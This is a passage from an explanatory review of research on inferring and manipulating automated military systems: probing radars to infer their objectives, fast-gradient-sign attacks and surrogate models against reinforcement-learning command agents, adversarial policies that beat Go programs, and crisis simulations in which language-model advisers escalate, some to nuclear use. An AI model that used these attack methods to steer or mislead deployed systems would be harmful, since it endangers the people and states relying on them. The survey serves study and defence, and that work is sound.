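The budget line is a + b = 3.33, so a must be more than 0.67. The same argument with the drones swapped shows that b must also be more than 0.67, so each lies between 0.67 and 2.67. The outsider has ruled out 40 per cent of the line before seeing the response, and a response in that 40 per cent would prove that the radar is not maximising a fixed utility. A small change in the prices has made an uninformative probe informative. But the remaining range is still wide, and an outsider who needed the radar to leave one drone almost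 unwatched could not yet rely on it to do so.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated a radar responding to 50 random probes with two components each. They gave the radar several utilities, including the product, and its responses passed the test each time. When they replaced these with independent random responses, the new responses failed with high probability. These results assume that the outsider measures every probe and response exactly.

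### Noise, and a better choice of probes

A drone's receiver will not measure the beam's time exactly, and a small error can create a contradiction where none exists. The researchers' answer is to ask how much slack the inequalities need. They add a term to each one,

u_s − u_t − λ_t α_t·(β_s − β_t) − λ_t Φ ≤ 0

and find the smallest Φ, zero or more, that makes them all solvable. Then they simulate the measurement noise many times, and record the largest slack that noise alone could call for. If noise would often produce a value as large as the one they found, they accept that the radar is a utility maximiser. If it would do so in fewer than, say, 5 per cent of cases, they reject the idea. A radar that really does maximise a utility then has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing.

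Radar 2 needs a slack of 0.125. If the receivers' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, noise alone would require that much slack only about once in 600 tries, and the outsider can safely reject. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it would do so 11 per cent of the time, and the outsider has to accept. At least with two probes, an error of between 5 and 10 per cent in measuring the responses is enough to hide a plain contradiction. The outsider must also know how noisy the receivers are, because the test depends on simulating that noise.

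The main danger is a false acceptance, where the outsider credits a radar with an objective it doesn't have. The paper's larger simulation used three drones and 20 probes, and the measured share of the radar's time had an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With randomly chosen probes, the test accepted practically every radar whose priorities changed at random each time, so it could not distinguish these radars from utility maximisers.

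The researchers then improved the probes by computer. In each round, the program nudges all 60 prices up or down at random, estimates the rate of false acceptances, does the same with the opposite nudges, and moves the prices in the direction that gave fewer false acceptances. After 200 rounds, the rate had fallen from 1 to about 0.2. If half of an opponent's radars are utility maximisers and the test wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, a radar that passes with the random probes still has about a 50 per cent chance of being a maximiser, compared with 83 per cent for one that passes with the improved probes.

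Tuning the probes took 800,000 simulated probes, from 200 rounds with two estimates each, at 100 trials per estimate and 20 probes per trial. No air force could fly that many against a real radar, so it would have to tune them on a simulated one and hope that the real radar is similar. The improvement also holds only against the alternative in the simulation, a radar with random priorities, which few armed forces would buy. A more realistic alternative is a radar that follows a hand-written table, and such a radar could fail Afriat's test while being perfectly predictable. If radar 2 gives the same two responses every time, for example, the outsider can predict them without a utility.

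### What the radar believes

A response rule acts on the radar's estimate of the drone's position, which can differ from the true position. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, Pattanayak and colleagues, 2020) shows how an outsider can infer that estimate. The outsider knows the drone's true position and observes, with some error, an action that depends on the radar's estimate. Applying a Kalman filter to those actions gives a continually updated guess at the estimate.

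Suppose a radar sets each new estimate of a drone's distance halfway between its old estimate and its latest measurement. If it had placed the drone at 10 kilometres and the drone is now at 14, the outsider expects the new estimate to be about 12. If the beam then points as though the drone were at 13, the outsider raises that guess by an amount that depends on how noisy the beam measurement is. Inferring the radar's estimate in this way helps the outsider tell whether an odd response comes from a different rule or from the usual rule applied to a poor estimate.

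To do the calculation, the outsider needs to know the radar's own tracking model, including the halfway weighting. The paper concedes that this is a large assumption. A real radar has to estimate how the drone tends to move, and the outsider would then have to work out what the radar had estimated.

### Learning goals without sending probes

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a decision-maker's objective, or reward, from its choices, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to collect a reward that the designer has specified. Krishnamurthy treats revealed preference as a more general form of inverse reinforcement learning, because the outsider chooses the probes and first tests whether the decision-maker has any objective, while the usual methods assume an objective and rely on observation alone.

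Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for an outsider who has to learn during the encounter. It assumes that an opponent mostly takes cheap paths, so that the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost:

probability of a path ∝ exp(−cost)

A neural network holds the current guess at the cost. Each time the program observes part of the opponent's path, it uses that guess to generate its own path. It then adjusts the network so that it assigns a lower cost to the observed path and a higher cost to the generated one. Once the observed and generated paths look alike, these adjustments cancel out. Earlier methods collect a large batch of paths before adjusting anything.

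In the test, a simulated radar chased a target through three-dimensional space, and its reward measured how precisely its signals could locate the target. The target tried to learn that reward. The researchers then ran a radar on the learned version and measured how much of the true reward it collected. Across five runs with different random starting points, the new method averaged 924.78 over all episodes, while three established methods averaged 423.49, 196.53 and 153.05. Because the average includes early episodes, it reflects how quickly each method learned as well as how accurately. The new method's lead was less consistent on standard test problems outside radar. With a simulated hopping robot, it scored 0.803 and the best of the other methods scored 0.799.

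The radar test was also easier than a real engagement would be. The true reward depended only on the relative positions of the radar and the target, and the researchers gave the network exactly that information. The program that imitated the radar used the same planning method and settings as the radar itself. A target in an actual engagement would have to guess what the reward depended on and how the radar planned its moves.

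A response rule is harder to infer when a radar does several jobs. The radar may switch between searching for new targets and avoiding detection, and a single reward cannot describe both. In *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition*, Feng, Jiang and Tang (2024) simulated a radar with three tasks: searching, avoiding detection, and sharing radio frequencies with others. They mixed 1,000 recorded sequences of actions from each task and removed the task labels. Their program estimates which task produced each sequence, fits a separate reward to each group, uses the rewards to improve the estimates, and repeats.

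With a single reward for all tasks, the better of two fitting methods predicted 48 per cent of the radar's actions wrongly. With several rewards, the same method got 7 per cent wrong and sorted all the sequences into the correct tasks. The other fitting method got stuck on a poor solution and was wrong 17 per cent of the time. A network that learned to predict actions from earlier ones, without estimating any goals, was wrong 14 per cent of the time. An outsider who only wants to predict a radar's actions may therefore not need to know its goals. Knowing them should help more in situations that the record doesn't cover, but this experiment did not test that.

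### Four assumptions

All these methods need an objective that stays the same, or at least one that switches between a few fixed versions. Suppose a radar maximises a × a × a × b during the first probe, which favours the first drone, and its operators then switch it to a × b × b × b. It will pick (1.5, 1) and then (1, 1.5), the same choices that made Radar 2 fail Afriat's test. An outsider would conclude from the test that the radar had no objective, although it had a clear one during each probe. A software update between probes would have the same effect. Feng and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their simulated radar keeps to one task throughout each sequence.

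The outsider must also see the responses. Radar suits the theory unusually well because a beam that tracks a drone necessarily reaches it. Feng and colleagues found that misreading up to 30 per cent of the actions did little harm, in a test with one task and 1,000 sequences. But never seeing an action is a worse problem than misreading it, and an outsider can't see most of what decision-support software recommends. In principle, a headquarters that divides a fixed number of aircraft among several threats resembles a radar that divides its time. But an outsider would have to work out how much of the headquarters' resources each flight takes up, and none of these papers attempts that.

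The number of observations also limits what an outsider can infer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 20 to 50 probes in each simulation, and Feng and colleagues' errors rose sharply when they cut the number of sequences from 1,000 towards ten. Weekly drone flights near a border might produce thousands of observations of routine tracking, but very few of how the radar behaves when its owner thinks an attack has begun, which is what a manipulator would most want to know. An outsider who assumes the radar maximises a utility could extrapolate from routine tracking to an attack, but only if the radar keeps the same utility in both.

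The last assumption is that the opponent doesn't know it is being studied. Manoeuvres that are informative enough to be good probes may also look odd and attract attention. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that radar operators who notice the probes may deliberately give worse responses to confuse the outsider. Inference then becomes a game in which each side has to reason about the other, a problem their 2020 paper leaves unsolved. Krishnamurthy's monograph also describes how a radar can give up a little performance to hide its utility function. An outsider watching such a radar might have a record that passes every test and still predict its next response badly.

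## Can a trained model be copied or steered from outside?

An outsider can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the objective behind a system's choices, or can ignore the objective and train a second model to respond as the first one does. The second approach is called model extraction, and an attacker can rehearse on the copy, known as a surrogate model. Researchers have copied small game-playing programs after watching a few thousand of their moves, and they have made stronger programs lose to opponents that barely play. They have had much less success in making a program take a particular action chosen by the attacker, which someone would need to do to provoke a specific military response.

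Nearly all the experiments use agents, programs that learned to play a game by reinforcement learning. An agent's response rule, called its policy, is its trained neural network.

How much an attacker can do depends on access. White-box access means having the network's weights. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, but an attacker who can run the agent as often as they like is in a very different position from one who can only watch the owner use it.

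### An attacker who has the network

The experiment that most closely resembles a headquarters gives the attacker full access to the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues at Purdue University and the US Army's research laboratory adapted the commercial strategy game StarCraft II to represent a battle between an armoured task force and an opposing battalion group. Their command agent directs tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and aircraft. Each turn, it orders each group either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine sectors of the map. Its input is a 256 by 256 pixel map image and a list of 287 numbers, such as the health and position of units. It attacks across a dry riverbed in one scenario, called TigerClaw, and defends Fort Irwin, a US Army training base, in the other.

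The attacker intercepts the agent's observations and alters them slightly before they reach it. The researchers chose the alterations with a standard technique, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the input would make the agent's preferred order less likely, then shifts each number in that direction by the same small amount, ε.

A toy agent shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it attacks whenever a weighted sum of its pixels is above zero, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. The attacker shifts each pixel in whichever direction lowers the sum, so all the shifts add up:

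change in the sum = ε × 0.001 × number of pixels

With ε at 0.1 and 65,536 pixels, the sum falls by 6.55, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only about 0.03. A real network is more complicated, but it behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are small. This simple example is also consistent with the study's finding that, for small values of ε, altering only the map did about as much damage as altering both the map and the 287 numbers, while altering only the numbers did little.

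The researchers ran 100 games at each setting, for two scenarios and two training methods. In three of the four combinations, the agent's median reward fell steeply even with ε at 0.05 or 0.08. Aircraft were critical to winning the TigerClaw battle, and with ε at 0.1, which the researchers judged the best compromise between damage and secrecy, the agent's aircraft finished with 2 per cent of their health and the enemy's with 77 per cent. The agent also sent troops to parts of the map with no enemy, or moved them back and forth around one spot. At Fort Irwin it had learned to pursue the attackers aggressively, but under attack it retreated towards the bottom of the map. Its losses there rose only slightly, because its units hardly fought.

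The fourth combination, an agent trained on TigerClaw with a method called A3C, gave almost the same orders with or without the tampering. It also played poorly without tampering. To test whether the training method explained the resistance, the researchers trained an agent with the other method, PPO, and stopped early so that it played about as badly. That agent resisted the attack too. Moderate changes to the input rarely changed either agent's orders. An agent that takes little account of its observations is hard to mislead but of little use to a commander. The researchers leave the wider pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, an armed force that improves its agent through ordinary training may also make it easier to disrupt.

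These results assume that the attacker has the weights and can rewrite the agent's observations. An enemy with that much access to a headquarters could also add a nonexistent tank battalion to the map. Small alterations are more useful only because staff looking at the same map might not notice them. The attack also pushes the agent away from its preferred order without controlling which order replaces it. The retreat at Fort Irwin would have suited an attacker who wanted one, but the researchers did not aim for it.

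### Why a copy can stand in for the original

An attacker who doesn't have the agent's weights can collect examples of its inputs and outputs and train a surrogate model on them. The attacker can then use the surrogate's weights to calculate inputs that mislead it. These inputs often mislead the original agent as well, an effect researchers call transfer.

Suppose a surrogate of the toy agent has the right sign for 60 per cent of the weights and the wrong sign for the rest. An input built to mislead the surrogate pushes the original's sum the intended way on 60 per cent of the pixels and the opposite way on the rest. The net push is 1.31, a fifth of what an attacker with the real weights could achieve. If the original's sum was between 0 and 1.31, the decision changes, even though the copy is mediocre. A copy with half the signs right would produce no net push. A surrogate trained on the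 same task usually does better than that, because it tends to learn the same features as the original.

Making the agent give a particular order is harder than making it give any order other than its original one. Suppose the toy agent has nine possible orders, computes a weighted sum for each, and gives the order with the highest sum. To change the decision, the attacker only has to push the leading sum below any one of the others. To get a particular order, the attacker has to raise that order's sum above all eight others, and an error in the surrogate about any of them can make the attempt fail.

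### An attacker who can run the agent at will

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, copied agents under roughly these conditions. Their attacker can operate the agent in its normal surroundings and record every situation and action, but cannot see how strongly the agent favoured one action over another and does not know how the owner trained it.

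The target's training method was unknown but turned out to matter, so the researchers began by inferring it. For each of two games, they trained 50 agents by each of five methods and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each agent, giving 12,500 sequences per game. They then trained a classifier to identify the method from the actions alone. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, the classifier was correct 82.4 per cent of the time on average, against 20 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 54 to 99 per cent depending on the method. When the target's network had one more layer than the networks the classifier had learned from, average accuracy fell to 71.6 per cent.

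In the next stage, one network plays the game and a second tries to distinguish its moves from the target's. The first network improves until the second can no longer tell them apart. With the correct training method, the researchers could repeat this until a copy earned as much reward as the original, but with the wrong method the copies rarely did. For a PPO target, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the original's in 97 per cent of situations, which is the best evidence that the researchers had copied the response rule and not just the skill.

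The researchers also trained an agent from scratch using the target's training method, without showing it any of the target's moves. It behaved quite differently from the target. A state that knew how an opponent had trained its software and copied the method could therefore end up with a system that responds differently, so it would still have to observe the opponent's system.

Chen and colleagues then used the video game Pong to test whether inputs built to mislead a stand-in would also mislead its target. They built 1,000 of these inputs on each stand-in, and more of them worked on the target when the two shared a training method. This supports their two-stage approach. But Pong has only six actions and Cart-Pole only two, and the researchers measured how closely a copy matched its original only in Cart-Pole. There would be much more to copy in a military agent with thousands of possible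 orders.

An attacker who can run the agent at will may not need to copy it. They can instead train an adversarial policy, a way of behaving that makes that particular agent act badly. The attacker controls only their own movements, as the pilot approaching a warship does, and doesn't alter the agent or the data sent to it.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) found such behaviour in contests between simulated robots. The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million steps, which was supposed to prepare them for a wide range of opponents. The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary had no access to the victim's weights and was rewarded only for winning.

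In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that went limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so unusual behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

The researchers confirmed the explanation by replacing the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This blinded runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, but it did worse than before against an ordinary blocker, losing 78 per cent. The adversary had exploited the same information that helped the runner against normal opponents. The air-defence crews in the Bekaa Valley faced a similar trade-off, since they needed their radars to see attackers, but the radars also showed them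 decoys.

The method did not always work. In simulated sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two, fewer than an ordinary opponent did. It did even worse in a version with four-legged robots, where 15 of the victim's input numbers describe the adversary's body, instead of 24. An attacker seems to be less effective when it can influence fewer of the victim's inputs.

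Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 per cent. But when the researchers trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it. This was a more recognisable way to block an opponent, and Gleave and colleagues took it as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually remove the attacks that rely on confusing the victim.

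Go has since provided a harder test, because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human player. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against one of them, KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it played Go badly by normal standards. Its best-known trick was to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surround it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and beat the program without a computer's help.

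The following year, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. These failures suggest that an armed force cannot rely on its software's high average performance, or on having fixed the last weakness found.

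An opponent would seldom be able to play millions of practice games against a fielded military system. They might come close by capturing the equipment, buying the same commercial model or building an accurate simulation. The victim model also has to stay the same. Gleave and colleagues kept theirs fixed and argue that this is realistic, because the owners of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a model once they have tested it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults.

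In all these games, the adversary was rewarded for winning. In principle, an attacker could instead reward it whenever the victim took a chosen action, such as firing, but neither the robot study nor the Go studies tested this. It would probably be harder, because a victim can lose a game in many ways and an adversary needs to find only one.

### An attacker who can only watch

An intelligence service watching an opponent's exercises cannot choose the situations it sees or repeat them. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) studies how well an attacker could copy an agent from a similarly limited record. The researchers trained Cart-Pole agents with three methods (DQN, A2C and PPO2) and gave the attacker 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 observations of each. A full game lasts 500 moves, so the longest record covers ten full games.

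The researchers then used each copy to build misleading inputs, which they gave to the original agent. The table shows how many times per 500-move game these inputs changed the original's action.

| Observations | DQN | A2C | PPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |

With 5,000 observations, the attacker could change about a third of the agent's moves. With 1,000, the results depended heavily on how the owner had trained the agent, and the attack barely worked against the DQN agent. An attacker who did not know the training method could not tell from the number of observations alone whether the copy was good enough to use.

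The records were short, but the attacker also needed an accurate replica of the game, because the copying method starts from the observations and then lets the copy practise on its own. The attacker also saw the agent's reward after every move. Cart-Pole is easy to simulate and its reward is well known, whereas an outsider watching an air-defence network would have to guess both how its environment behaves and what its reward is. To exploit the copy, the attacker still had to alter the agent's observations directly, so watching was enough only for the copying stage.

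Behzadan and Hsu also asked how often an attacker would need to interfere. They trained an adversary to decide, at each move, whether to force the target to take the worst available action. On average, the adversary forced 6 to 11 moves per game, which made the target lose at least 477 of roughly 500 points. A few well-timed mistakes can therefore do a lot of damage, but the experiment does not show that an attacker could cause them, because it assumed that every attempt to force an action would succeed.

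### Getting the action the attacker chose

Most of this evidence concerns agents that perform worse. That is enough for an enemy already at war, which benefits if a command agent sends its aircraft to any wrong place. A third party trying to set two states against each other needs a more specific result, and its attempt fails if the manipulated system retreats, hesitates or sends its forces to an empty valley.

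*A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework designed to help owners find weaknesses in a decision support system before using it. The researchers, who work at MITRE, a US research organisation, tested it on CyberStrike, a game they built in which an agent controls four hackers attacking a network of eight computers. Some computers defend others, and a hacker who attacks a defended computer is out for the rest of the game. The agent has to discover which computers defend which others, then work inwards to its target. It receives 100 numbers as input and can point each hacker at any of the eight computers or at none, which allows 6,561 combined orders.

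The researchers trained five agents, two with DQN and three with A2C, built attacks on each, and tried every attack on all five. Each attack changed one of the 100 numbers at one moment. The researchers calculated the change from the internals of the agent they built the attack on, aiming for either an order to do nothing or the order most typical of that agent's lost games.

When the attacks were used on the two DQN agents they had been built for, one agent gave the attacker's chosen order 45.8 per cent of the time and the other 2.3 per cent. The first figure is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that an attacker can select an agent's action from a large number of alternatives, since a random change would produce the chosen order about once in 6,560 tries. But the attack on the second agent nearly always failed to produce the chosen order, even though that agent had the same type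 of network and learned the same game by the same basic method. The agents differed in their training, with one practising in a game where hacks always worked and the other in a series of increasingly unpredictable versions.

When Bissey and colleagues took an attack built on another agent and used it on a DQN agent, it never produced the order the attacker had chosen. Against A2C agents, attacks built on another agent rarely produced the chosen order, but they did so about as often as attacks built on the target itself. How often an attack changed an A2C agent's order at all depended mostly on which agent was attacked, and hardly on which agent the attack was built on. This may only mean that the A2C agents were easy to disturb.

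This result is compatible with the transfer that Chen and colleagues found between agents with the same training method, because the two studies measured different things. In CyberStrike, producing the chosen order means matching all four hackers' instructions, a much stricter test than making an attack work in Pong. And although CyberStrike's five agents had learned the same game, none was a copy of another. An attacker with a close copy might do better than the zero that Bissey and colleagues recorded between DQN agents. Testing this would require copying an agent by watching it, building attacks on the copy that aim at one order among thousands, and counting how often the original gives that order. None of these experiments combines all three steps.

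Even a successful attack on one decision may not produce the result the attacker wants. The researchers played each attacked game to the end to see how many of the defenders' computers survived. The most damaging number to falsify was the agent's input for whether computer 3 was defending computer 2. Hiding that connection in the middle of a game increased the average number of surviving computers, as the attacker wanted, but hiding it in the first two moves reduced the number. Only simulating the whole game revealed whether the attack would help or hurt the attacker.

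The fewer options a system has, the smaller the difference between stopping it from taking one action and making it take a particular other one. In Cart-Pole there are two, so an attacker who stops the agent from pushing left has made it push right. Similarly, if a system can only fire or hold fire, any input that changes its decision to hold makes it fire. This makes simple automated defences a more plausible target for steering than a command agent with thousands of possible orders, even though an attacker has many more inputs to work with in the command agent's network. But the Cart-Pole attacker could write false numbers straight into the agent's input. Someone trying to make a ship's gun fire would have to put something in front of its radar, and the misleading pattern would have to survive the radar's processing.

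## Are language models used as military advisers predictable enough to exploit?

An outsider who wants to study a language model may not need model extraction, because the same model or a closely related one is often commercially available. Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights, so anyone who downloads one has white-box access.

Someone who wants a headquarters to conclude that a cargo ship is carrying weapons parts could show the public model different manifests and see how often it draws that conclusion. The headquarters would not notice. The company selling the model might, as Anthropic did with its Iran-linked user, but nobody else sees what a person asks a downloaded model.

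Such a rehearsal is useful only if the model responds similarly each time it faces the same situation, and the model inside the headquarters responds like the public one. Researchers have been running language models through simulated crises since 2023, mostly to find out whether they are dangerous advisers, but the results also show how predictable the models are.

### The same crisis, run again and again

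*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put one model in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. A nation that postured twice and opened peace talks once would score 6 for the day.

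Researchers tested five models in three starting situations, running each model ten times in each situation. All five escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two simulated weeks. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day. The researchers concluded that the escalation followed no reliably predictable pattern.

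They based that conclusion on reading the runs, and did not test whether a person or a program could forecast the jumps. The averages were much steadier than the individual runs. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9, 21.9 and 17.8 in the three situations, while Claude 2.0 averaged 4.8, 6.7 and 3.4. An outsider could have confidently predicted which of these two models would escalate more, but not the day on which it would escalate. Those models are old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer ones.

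*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly in a larger experiment. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and some of the wording, then asked eight models every version five times, shuffling the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

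All five answers matched on 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, at least four matched on 67 per cent, and at least three on 85 per cent or more. These counts imply that a single run predicts the next answer to the same prompt about two times in three. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Consistency varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five matching answers on 72 per cent of the prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on only 25 per cent. Consistency also varied between prompts, which matters more to an opponent who can test the model beforehand. If they control enough of what the headquarters sees, they can look for a situation in which the model nearly always gives the same answer, and use that one. The experiment can't show how often an outsider would have that much control.

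The outsider would also have to rehearse with the model advising the right country. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the name of the state receiving the advice, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 10 per cent for the United States and 31 per cent for North Korea. Some of this difference may reflect real policy. In a sample of the models' reasoning that the researchers read, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

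*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) estimates the models' apparent preferences. It puts eight models into six roles in a simulated dispute over Greenland and fits a utility function to each model's choices in each role, much as Krishnamurthy does with radars. Each of the 48 fits used at least 1,613 observations. In every case the study checked, the estimates had the same signs and order as those from fits that pooled all of a model's roles. The tendencies were therefore stable enough to estimate within one game. But this kind of fit produces estimates even if a model has no fixed objective, whereas Afriat's test can reject the hypothesis that it has one. The most useful test for an outsider would be whether the estimates predict escalation in a different set of scenarios, but that test is still only planned.

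### What a rehearsal leaves out

Jensen and colleagues warn that a deployed model may behave differently from the public version because of its instructions, documents and tools. A rehearsal on the public version also leaves out the owner's settings, the way staff word their questions, and any fine-tuning (further training, for instance on military material).

Fine-tuning can make the largest difference. Rivera and colleagues tested both the ordinary version of GPT-4 and the base version, which OpenAI hadn't yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the neutral scenario, the ordinary version never used a nuclear weapon, while the base version chose nuclear action 7 per cent of the time. The comparison isn't perfect, because the base version could read less text at once and the researchers had to leave out the history of past actions. An armed force also wouldn't field the base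 version as it is. But fine-tuning for military use could shift a model's behaviour part of the way towards that of either version, and the opponent wouldn't know how far.

A closely related model can also be a poor stand-in. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, yet GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models in that study and GPT-4 was among the least. Jensen and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 gave very similar answers about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but differed significantly on escalation. An outsider who had checked a stand-in on one of these topics could therefore still be wrong about the other.

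The settings matter too. A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate a score and then draws one at random, with the odds depending on a setting called temperature:

probability of a word ∝ exp(score ÷ temperature)

Suppose a model must choose between "hold", with a score of 1, and "fire", with a score of 0. It writes "hold" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5, and almost always near zero.

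Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested two ways to reduce escalation in the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game, using a small open-weight model from Mistral. They ran ten games at each setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. In other games, they kept the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted. The average score fell to 2.76, and nuclear strikes, which were already rare, disappeared.

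Elbaum and Panter see this as a reason not to restrict such models, since any user can make these changes at no cost. But because one setting or one sentence halved the model's escalation, an opponent who had rehearsed against the model without that change would have expected a much more aggressive adviser. The calmer adviser was also more consistent. At a temperature of 1, scores ranged from about 1 to 12 across games, while at 0.01 they ranged from about 1 to 5. An owner who makes the model safer in this way therefore also makes it easier to predict for anyone who learns or guesses the settings.

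A low temperature doesn't remove all the variation in a model's advice, because its answers still change with how staff word their questions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) had five models write advice to a president in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The researchers compared every pair of answers in each set of 20, using a score that runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms raises the score by only 0.08 on average, while changing the meaning raises it by 0.37. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a difference in meaning, and all five models gave advice that differed in meaning from one run to the next.

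The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this could change the advice more than random sampling did. An outsider who knew the model, its settings and the facts of the crisis would still have to guess how a staff officer had phrased the request. The models were more consistent when they responded to a specific incident, in which a ship's weapon misfired and killed people on the other side. This may be partly because the researchers gave the model the same earlier advice each time, but the result is still relevant to exploitation because an opponent can stage an incident.

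Instructions from political leaders can have surprising effects. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts, who played a wargame in 21 teams. In the game, a US carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first set rules for using a new automated weapon, then choose a response after learning that it has misfired and killed Chinese crew members. The models simulated a whole team playing the same game, usually including its discussion, in 80 games for each version of the set-up.

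The briefing included three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per 100 with these priorities than without them. GPT-4 did not fire more often with them, but it was less likely to order the crew to hold fire. A rehearsal that left out the priorities would therefore have underestimated how often GPT-3.5 fired. Neither model's choices changed significantly when the researchers described all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

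An erratic model may still be easier to predict than the officers it advises, so the experts are a useful comparison. Human teams that chose aggressive rules in the first move also acted aggressively in the second about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 99 per cent for GPT-4. After a de-escalatory first move, the figures were 67 per cent for the human teams, 85 for GPT-3.5 and 73 for GPT-4. By this measure the models were at least as regular as the people. The measure is crude, though, because the researchers counted 12 of the 14 possible second moves as aggressive, including gathering intelligence at home. With only 21 human teams, the human figures could also be off by 19 points.

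### A deadline changes the adviser

The sharpest change in behaviour appeared in a tournament between newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced their intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 described actions, to which Payne had assigned hidden values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

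GPT-5.2 was the most cautious player in the nine games with no stated deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175, roughly a show of nuclear readiness, and it lost all four games against the other models. In the 12 games with a deadline, its median rose to 900 and it won six of eight. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both conditions.

If deadlines make GPT-5.2 take greater risks, an opponent could exploit that by imposing one, for instance with an ultimatum. But Payne acknowledges that he built deadlines into particular scenarios and did not test them separately. GPT-5.2's games with deadlines included a fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, while its games without them concerned alliances and shifts in power. A leader might reasonably take greater risks in the first group even with unlimited time. Running the same scenario with and without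 a deadline would show whether the deadline itself changes the model's behavior.

The result looks more or less dangerous depending on what counts as nuclear behaviour. This table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of Payne's thresholds.

| Threshold | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125 or more) | 93% | 100% | 100% |
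| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Threat of a strategic strike (850 or more) | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 14% | 0% | 7% |

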